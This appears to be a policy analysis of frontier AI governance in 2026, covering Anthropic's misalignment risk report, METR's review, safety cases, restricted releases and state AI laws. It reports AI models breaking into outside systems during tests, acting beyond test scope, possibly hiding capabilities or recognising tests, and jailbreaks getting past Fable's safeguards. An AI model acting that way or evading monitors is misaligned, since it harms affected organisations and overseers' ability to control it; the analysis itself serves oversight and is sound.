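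Because the definition uses the word "expect", Anthropic could acknowledge the threshold without withdrawing what it had written about its existing models. Acting on an expectation is also cautious, since a company that waits to observe a doubling will have less time to prepare. But investors learned of the decision from the filing one day after customers received a model whose system card gave a different impression.

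### What meeting the threshold required

Anthropic's own plan for this threshold consists mainly of security, monitoring and disclosure:

- finish ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security problems, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from the company's published principles;
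- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their internal workings, and try to fool its own auditing methods;
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined;
- report on all of this, with a review by at least one credible and disinterested outside expert.

The company had launched part of this work, the security projects, by April. Meeting the threshold also activated the commitments to delay that depend on competitors, though these are unlikely to apply when several companies are close together. A full outside review became compulsory for any risk report on such models if its public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions.

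The plan does not include a pause. Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole do much more, including making a strong argument that even top-tier states could not steal a model and that malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, could not use one to cause a catastrophe. It does not promise to meet that standard if other companies do not. The research threshold therefore determines how much Anthropic must investigate and explain, but its executives still decide whether to continue.

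### The argument on misalignment in the August report

The longest argument in the August report concerns misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Anthropic considers eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. It might hold back effort on safety research, deliberately undermine that research, plant flaws in code or training data to help later models, copy itself out of the company, run inside the company without authorisation, or interfere with other AI developers or governments.

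Anthropic distinguishes known misalignment from unknown misalignment, which could appear across many situations or only in particular contexts. For each kind, it breaks the risk into the chance that the misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. It uses eight claims to assign values to these factors.

| Anthropic's claim | Main support | Main weakness |
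|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | They do badly when tested on hidden reasoning and disguised actions | A model that could hide its abilities might hide them in the tests |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Known misbehaviour has mostly served the task at hand | Anthropic had not yet studied one serious incident |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, training experiments, alignment tests | Models may recognise the tests |
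| 4. Expected harm from unknown misalignment in particular contexts is low | Similar evidence, held with less confidence | The context might be a belief that nobody is testing |
| 5. Safeguards would probably limit harm from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | A model would need many attempts, and monitors would probably catch one | Monitoring has missed serious events |
| 6. They would be somewhat likely to limit harm from the kind in claim 3 | Partly the same monitoring | Misalignment that stayed hidden this long might also evade monitoring |
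| 7. The eight routes cover the risk well enough | Anthropic's analysis of each route | A real failure may take a route not on the list |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Such a plot would be hard to hide | Outsiders can check little of this |

Mowshowitz raises several of these weaknesses, though he accepts most of the claims for current models. He rejects claims 6 and 7.

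Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if claim 1 were false. It bases much of its confidence on not having seen worse behaviour, which is reassuring only if models are bad at hiding it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a modest doubt about the shared assumption, claim 1, can account for most of the risk. Suppose pervasive misalignment has a 2 per cent chance of existing and, if it exists, a 20 per cent chance of escaping every safeguard. The combined risk is 0.4 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that claim 1 is wrong, and that the two figures would then be 10 and 80 per cent. The combined risk rises to about 1.2 per cent, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the case in which claim 1 is wrong.

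Anthropic lists four limitations. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, they may recognise tests more often than it believes, and misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it believes. Most of these are reasons a lack of bad signs might be misleading, so they bear on the central assumption.

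### From "very low" to "low"

In April, Anthropic described the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models" and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August, the eight claims still implied a very low risk from the routes considered, but Anthropic rated the risk "low" rather than "very low" because it had become less certain of the argument.

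Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a July search of about 141,000 test transcripts, in which the company found three cases of its models breaking into real outside systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth case, which dated from January. Mowshowitz pointed out that the company had noticed none of these cases until events at OpenAI prompted a review. That weakens claim 5, which depends on monitors catching at least one of many attempts.

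Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a scan that misses about half of such incidents could still have found all four. Anthropic's scan also relied on one of the company's own models to recognise misbehaviour by similar models.

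The UK AI Security Institute had reported another incident on 4 August. In nine of its 43 test runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published the risk report ten days later without having reviewed the transcripts. Its own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), did not appear until 23 October. A company can reasonably publish on schedule and lower its confidence in the meantime, as Anthropic did, but claim 2 was about the harm to expect from known misalignment, and the company had not yet examined one of the most serious known examples.

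### METR's different reasons for agreeing

METR's review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the company removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

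Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on their view that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also came to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

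METR agreed with the rating, but the argument for it relied mainly on the model's limited capability. That kind of argument gets weaker with each new model, and METR's own tests had failed to find an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities. An argument based mainly on safeguards and alignment evidence might have held for the next model too. Anthropic anticipates this problem in its policy, which allows an early argument to rely heavily on what models cannot do but expects later ones to add monitoring, access restrictions and evidence that models do not tend to deceive. According to METR, those additions were not yet strong enough to replace limited capability as the main basis for the argument.

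### Safety cases

Anthropic's misalignment argument closely resembles a safety case. A safety case breaks one overall claim, such as that staff can use a model for research without an unacceptable risk of sabotage, into smaller claims, each supported by evidence, and lists the assumptions that connect them. A critic can accept the evidence and still reject a connection, or show that two apparently separate claims rest on the same assumption.

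The method also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which needs a positive reason to think the model is safe for the planned use, and an inconclusive test does not provide one. The method helps most when no test can settle the question, because the developer can combine partial evidence from several sources. But the developer can also write a persuasive document that is poorly supported, because it chooses the structure, the evidence and often the readers.

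OpenAI introduced safety cases in autumn 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet and the company paused training and testing of its most capable models for eleven days. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes safety cases as part of the same process as the company's new reviews before internal use and release. Reviewing a model before internal use matters because both this incident and the Hugging Face break-in happened before the models involved were released.

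Parts of such a case are much easier to test than a model's intentions. OpenAI reported that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, that its strongest models continually try to break the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff can repeat a shutdown and time it, but they cannot measure as directly whether a model would try to avoid one. A developer therefore has good reason to rest as much of its case as possible on controls that work even if the model is misaligned.

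### Outside reviewers and their access

A safety case can convince readers only to the extent that they can check its evidence, and most of that evidence is confidential. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, "employee-like" access so they could verify the company's safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

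OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on 16 November. Staff from four organisations will have access to some internal models and training processes to study how the company prevents and detects undesirable behaviour by its models. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said this fell far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages.

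One of the four, Apollo Research, said it can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who wanted to warn them about a rushed test would probably hesitate. Von Arx argued that such conversations are valuable because employees can tell outside assessors what the assessors have failed to ask about.

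OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Starting with limited access is defensible if the access later widens. Assessors with a fixed list of questions can check whether a particular safeguard works, but they would struggle to find a problem that nobody has told them about.

Access does not guarantee independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too socially close to Anthropic, and that it has no authority the company cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or who are related to, in a relationship with or living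 with anyone who works there, but it does not bar friends.

METR has answered part of this criticism. Within three weeks, it published two reviews that contradicted Anthropic on important points. In one, it questioned a public statement about the company's speed of research. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a disagreement but cannot make Anthropic change a rating or withhold a model, and it needs the company's permission to return.

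Readers also have to take much of METR's work on trust. In the eleven-week study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about acceleration, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose any redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, so readers at least know where evidence is missing. The short October review had no redactions. Giving evaluators more access may therefore leave the public able to check less of what they saw.

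### Does a threshold that moves still constrain?

Put simply, the complaint about Anthropic's threshold is that the company changed the definition as its models approached it. Anthropic removed the comparison to an entry-level researcher from its policy two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out that its models had reached that level. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to adjust a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks they should honour it even then, because a commitment is worth little if the company can decide afterwards that it doesn't apply.

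Anthropic can reasonably reply that automating a junior job was only a proxy for what it feared, AI progress too fast to control. A model could do a junior researcher's work without speeding up the company much, if ideas or computing power were the bottleneck. It could also greatly speed up research while remaining very bad at some junior tasks. The rate of progress is a more direct measure of the danger, and outsiders with enough access can estimate it, as METR did. Mowshowitz himself finds the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. The new threshold was also within reach, since Anthropic declared it met less than nine months after introducing the first version.

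The old lower threshold would not have required much more of Anthropic either. It mainly required a written case about misalignment, which the company produced anyway and now has to update in every risk report. Version 3.0 weakened the policy more by removing the promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards. Under the earlier policy, a dramatic acceleration of AI research would have required protections that Anthropic had not fully worked out. When Anthropic met the successor to that threshold in November, it had to do more security work, monitoring and outside review, but it could continue.

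The defence of the new definition is sound but incomplete, because a better measure constrains a company only if someone has fixed how to interpret it. With estimates running from 1.1 to 2.9, Anthropic could justify saying in August either that the threshold had been met or that it had not. It could limit that discretion by naming the index and baseline it will use and by treating the threshold as met whenever it cannot exclude a doubling. It could also apply any looser definition only to models it has not yet trained, so that no one could loosen the threshold for a model already awaiting a decision.

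## Options between full release and refusal

A company that cannot determine whether a model is safe can still release it with restrictions. These should address the specific safety doubts that remain and help the company learn more after launch.

| Option | Doubt it addresses | New evidence it can produce | Who usually reviews the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users only | Whether people would misuse a known ability | What identified users do with it | The developer, with reports from users |
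| Some functions blocked | Whether a particular ability is dangerous | How often people need the blocked function, and why | The developer |
| Stricter classifiers | Whether the safeguards miss attacks | False alarms and reported jailbreaks | The developer and outside testers |
| No programming interface or open weights | Whether people could automate misuse or strip out the safeguards | How people use the model inside one product | The developer |
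| A small first group of users | How the model behaves in real work | Faults that tests did not reveal | The developer and the group |
| A pre-set condition for withdrawal | Whether serious problems will appear later | Incidents, compared with a fixed trigger | Whoever the condition names |

A restriction can easily fail to address the risk that prompted it. Vetting users does little if the worry is that the model itself will act harmfully, because honest customers may give it access to important systems. Releasing the model to a small group first, like running a short test, will probably not reveal rare failures.

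### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI tried an early form of conditional release in February 2019. It withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a version about a twelfth of the size, then released larger ones in May and August and the full model in November.

Between release stages, OpenAI and outside researchers studied the risks. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence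 of misuse, and it released the full model.

The delay gave researchers time to produce useful evidence, but OpenAI had not said publicly what result would stop the next stage. The lack of misuse was also weak evidence about the full model, since OpenAI had released only smaller versions to the public. OpenAI did not fully control the timing either, because in August two Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

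### Why open weights rule out withdrawal

OpenAI could not have reversed any stage of GPT-2's release, because it published the weights each time. A developer can delete its download page, but copies remain on computers it does not control. The developer cannot monitor those copies, update their safeguards or ban their users, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. It can only choose whether to release the next, more capable version.

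Weights given only to vetted people can still leak. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA models with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. A developer can close the account of a vetted user who misuses a hosted model, but it cannot take back weights once they are out. OpenAI cited this difference when it delayed an open-weight model in 2025.

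### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

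Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, by the software developer Willison (2026), supported the restriction.

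In this case, the model's ability was clear, but Anthropic doubted whether it could build safeguards strong enough to stop misuse. It therefore planned to try new ones first on a less capable Opus model, where a failure would do less harm. It also promised a public report within 90 days on what it had learned.

By 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company acknowledged that checking, disclosing and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck, so the number found is a poor measure of how much safer software became.

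Glasswing also produced better evidence about the model than about its future safeguards. The partners were using the model for work that a public version would have to block, and they had no reason to attack it as a criminal would, so Anthropic needed separate tests of the safeguards.

### One model, two versions

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Mythos 5 lacked Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic said it wanted to release Fable safely and quickly, even if the safeguards were too broad at first.

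Fable's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the practice of collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user.

The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This figure measures inconvenience to users, not how many attacks the safeguards missed. It also obscures large differences between users, since a biologist could have triggered the safeguards in nearly every session and a novelist in none.

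For cybersecurity, Anthropic was still unsure whether the classifiers would withstand attack. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief test. Anthropic expected that determined attackers might eventually succeed, so it aimed to make attacks slow and difficult enough to detect. It required all prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days to help it spot attacks spread over many requests.

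Anthropic was also unsure about Fable 5's ability in biology, so it blocked almost all biology requests at launch. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

One of Fable's restrictions, on help with developing advanced AI models, was hidden from users. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After protests, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible. Hiding a restriction also deprives a developer of evidence, because users cannot report false alarms they don't know about.

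The safeguards also made independent testing harder. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, and that some evaluators withheld confidential questions because of the storage rule. A developer that restricts a model in order to gather evidence may therefore need to give outside testers separate access.

### Withdrawal conditions

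Before launching a model, a company can set a withdrawal condition that specifies what would take the model off the market, who decides whether the condition has been met, and what would bring the model back. Some conditional drug approvals work similarly. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 contained no such condition, and within three days the company and the US government disagreed about whether the model should stay available.

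Researchers at Amazon got past Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop almost all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. That is a good argument that the jailbreak added little danger, but Anthropic made it only after the order, and there was no agreed standard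 for judging it.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but caused more false alarms in routine coding. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong.

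Anthropic then began drafting a shared scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Anthropic promised to start countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity, but its proposal did not set a score at which it would withdraw a model. A developer could add a withdrawal rule by agreeing, for example, to suspend a model if a named outside tester confirmed a universal jailbreak, and to restore it only when that tester could no longer bypass the model's safeguards. Developers can withdraw a hosted model without such a rule, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update in 2025, but they then have to choose the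 standard during a crisis.

### Which limits Anthropic loosened

On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards after rewriting the classifier's rules and consulting experts inside and outside the company. In its tests, the narrower safeguards sent biology requests to a weaker model about 85 per cent less often. Fable could now answer most everyday health and educational questions, but Anthropic still blocked it from virology, toxicology and molecular design.

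Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity limits with Fable 5.1 in September. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its coding tool could expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop came from allowing Fable to look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them, so the figure does not mean that the classifiers had become 60 per cent more accurate. Anthropic still chose a wide safety margin because the new model was more capable.

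Anthropic also offers some of Mythos's abilities without direct access to the model. In August, it began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to approve. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer because users receive a list of flaws or a patch and cannot ask for an attack. Such a product addresses doubts about misuse well if the model stays within its task. It helps less if the model might insert a flaw of its own, which the person approving the patch would have to notice.

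Other limits stayed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that many biology and cybersecurity requests to the November model still go to weaker ones.

Evidence gathered after a release tends to favour looser limits. Users complain when a classifier blocks harmless requests, and developers can count these errors, but successful attackers have good reason to keep quiet. Before relaxing the classifier, a developer therefore needs to test it against new attacks as well as measure how many harmless requests it blocks.

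### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI bases access more on who the user is. In February 2026, it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security professionals whose legitimate work its safeguards might block. Ordinary users got a model that refused clearly malicious requests, and classifiers monitored for suspicious activity. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme, but they still had to follow OpenAI's usage rules.

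In April, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions for vetted users, and planned to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses their most sensitive abilities.

The programme addresses doubt about a user's intentions, which are often unclear from the wording of a request. OpenAI's example was a request to exploit a known flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 either flagged the conversation or declined and offered defensive help. Under trusted access, the model built a vulnerable server and a working demonstration of the attack.

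Identity checks make users easier to trace but cannot prove that those users mean well. The checks also fail if someone steals an approved account. OpenAI says it has since renamed the programme Daybreak Access and divided it into tiers, and that the checks for individuals now cover hardware security keys as well as identity.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI intends to update its models and safeguards as it learns from their use. So the company sets the entry criteria, monitors the users and interprets their behaviour. An outside reviewer could check samples of accepted and rejected applications and of the activity OpenAI flagged.

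### Unequal access

Vetting gives AI companies power over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, and earn money from the access they grant. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. By June, the company had admitted roughly 200 organisations, but estimated that hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

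Anthropic replies that protecting widely used software also protects people who never get access to the model. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It has also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. OpenAI says it uses objective criteria so that defenders of all sizes can qualify.

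Access has since widened. In October, Anthropic opened applications for three tiers of access, and its *Cyber Verification Program* accepts customers on paid individual plans. But applying doesn't guarantee access, and in September Mythos 5.1 was still available only to some US organisations. Figures on acceptance rates and waiting times, broken down by applicant size and country, would show how far the objection still holds.

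### Limits lifted without a public test

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed for general release and knew of no other developer that had. One week later, it released Fable 5 and said its safeguards were robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from a handful of users to a public release in less than three months.

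The two statements may be consistent. In the first, Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but Fable's were deliberately imprecise. The company had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch, brought in outside testers and published results. But it had not said in advance what result would be good enough, so readers cannot tell whether the safeguards met its original standard or the standard changed.

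The storage rule is a clearer example. In June, Anthropic defended 30-day storage as part of its protection against jailbreaks. In September, it announced a replacement that would keep the data on customers' own systems. Until the replacement was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with no storage. This was a concession to customers' privacy, but Anthropic relaxed a protection before the substitute was available, and in its announcement it cited no test showing that this was safe.

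### Leaks

Restricted access can fail through a stolen account, a careless partner or a fault in the developer's own systems. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* includes a headline about unauthorised users gaining access to Mythos, but a headline alone is weak evidence. Anthropic failed for a year to apply its biological classifiers to contractors, which is much stronger evidence that a company can lose track of who has an unrestricted model.

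Restrictions still have some value when access leaks. A developer that hosts its model can cut off an intruder, and a few unauthorised users are less dangerous than a public release. Distillation is harder to undo, because a competitor that has copied some of a model's abilities keeps them after losing access. Even without leaks, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A limited release is therefore most useful when defenders can fix the problems they find before other companies have similar models.

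## What is written down about a borderline decision

When safety evidence is unclear, a written record lets a board, a regulator or a later executive check whether a release decision was reasonable given what the company knew at the time. It also makes it harder for the company to change its standard afterwards. Most documents behind a release stay inside the company, though some reports go to authorities in confidence. The public usually sees only the system card.

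### OpenAI's internal reports

OpenAI's staff write the Capabilities Report first. In a borderline case, its most useful part is likely to be the observations that affect how to interpret the test scores, such as that a grader was faulty or that a time limit held the model back.

If the model needs safeguards, OpenAI then writes a Safeguards Report. It includes the evidence on the safeguards and the residual risk, along with any notable limitations of this information. Staff are also supposed to set a level that each safeguard has to reach, so readers can compare the result with that level instead of relying on a general statement that the safeguard is strong.

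OpenAI can use an existing Safeguards Report to cover a later model, so it does not write new reports for every release. The framework applies only if a release could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing report addresses. Whether an old report still applies can itself be a borderline decision, and the Safety Advisory Group settles ambiguous cases.

OpenAI keeps a record of the reports the group receives, its decision and its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, although OpenAI may limit what it shares if the information is highly sensitive.

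The framework does not require the group to record minority views, or the chief executive to write down the reasons for rejecting the group's advice. A later reader might therefore find a single recommendation and a decision, with no sign that the advisers disagreed.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring some structured safety documentation much earlier, before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework for these practices.

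### System cards and their gaps

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each risk it tracks, its reasons for the decision, and anything else that was decisive. If the model is above a High threshold, OpenAI also promises to describe the safeguards. It can redact or summarise this information where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will publish such findings with each frontier model, but developers have sometimes released a model without a system card.

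Critics have found gaps even in detailed cards. Kaur found failure rates per response and red teams' success rates missing. Other gaps concern the standard for judging results, as in AI Lab Watch's complaint about ChatGPT agent. If a company reports dozens of scores without specifying what result would have worried it, readers cannot tell whether it set the pass mark before or after seeing them.

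Developers have good reasons to leave some information out. A full account of how a model nearly designed a working pathogen could help an attacker, and details of a classifier's weaknesses could help people get past it. But these reasons rarely apply to the number of trials, the margin of error or the date the company set its threshold.

### The EU's Model Report

The European Union asks a company most directly why it released a model. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that these developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice.

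Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer writes a Model Report for the European Commission's AI Office. The developer must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it used, and name the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. The public may see only a summary, without sensitive details.

The last requirement is especially useful for a borderline decision. If a company considers a model acceptable because testers have found no universal jailbreak, discovering one would undermine that justification. A company that writes this down before launch will find it harder to argue later that the jailbreak doesn't matter.

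In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to documenting both the justification and these conditions, drawing on recommendations from its advisory group and, where available and appropriate, outside experts. It promises "appropriate safety margins" but gives no figures. It has not yet set risk tiers for harmful manipulation, such as covert political influence campaigns, because its methods in that area are still exploratory. OpenAI therefore has no published level to measure a model against when it justifies a decision about that risk.

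OpenAI says it will update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training, a new use of the model or a serious incident, has materially undermined the justification. It also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable one in less than a month. The last exception could matter a good deal for a company that releases models often, since people may keep using the older model long after its successor appears.

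### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers of such models whose annual revenue is above $500 million.

These developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took to follow their safety framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

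The law does not require a developer to explain why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. A company could comply by summarising an inconclusive test and announcing the release, without explaining how the test affected its decision.

Developers can make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether a redaction hid an awkward result. However, this rule covers only information removed from a published document, so it would not preserve an internal objection that the document never included.

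SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that gives an honest and reasonable judgement on unclear evidence is therefore protected if it turns out to be wrong. The exception may not protect a company that publicly describes a result as reassuring but records it internally as inconclusive.

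A company does not need a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents, which are narrowly defined. If a model escaped its developer's control and broke into another company without hurting anyone, the developer might have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The public cannot obtain the summaries or the incident reports through California's public records law.

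The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same rules on transparency reports, misleading statements and redactions, and it doesn't require an explanation of why the risk is acceptable either. It differs mainly in reporting and penalties.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
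| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule set by the developer | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule agreed with the state |
| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred |
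| Imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First annual report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the earlier version had set maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million. The smallest company covered has annual revenue of about $500 million, so a $1 million penalty would cost it about 0.2 per cent of that. For larger developers, the prospect of an investigation probably matters more than the fine.

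New York also requires large developers to file a statement identifying their owners and contacts, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day they fail to do so, according to the New York State Senate. A new state office will receive these statements and can make further rules, perhaps including ones that ask for more of the reasoning behind a release. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

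### Enforcement so far

In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The following month he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

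These are allegations, and they concern development and testing more than a decision to release a model on borderline evidence. But if a court has to decide whether safety claims were deceptive, it will probably compare the company's public statements with what its staff wrote internally. That may lead some companies to keep better records of borderline decisions and others to write less down.

The other regimes have had little time to produce a record. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026, and New York's law is not yet in force.

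### What safety frameworks commit companies to

Laws in California and New York allow penalties for developers that break their own safety frameworks, so the value of these laws depends partly on what the frameworks promise. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. For each company on each criterion, they gave a score, quoted the relevant passages, explained their reasoning and suggested improvements.

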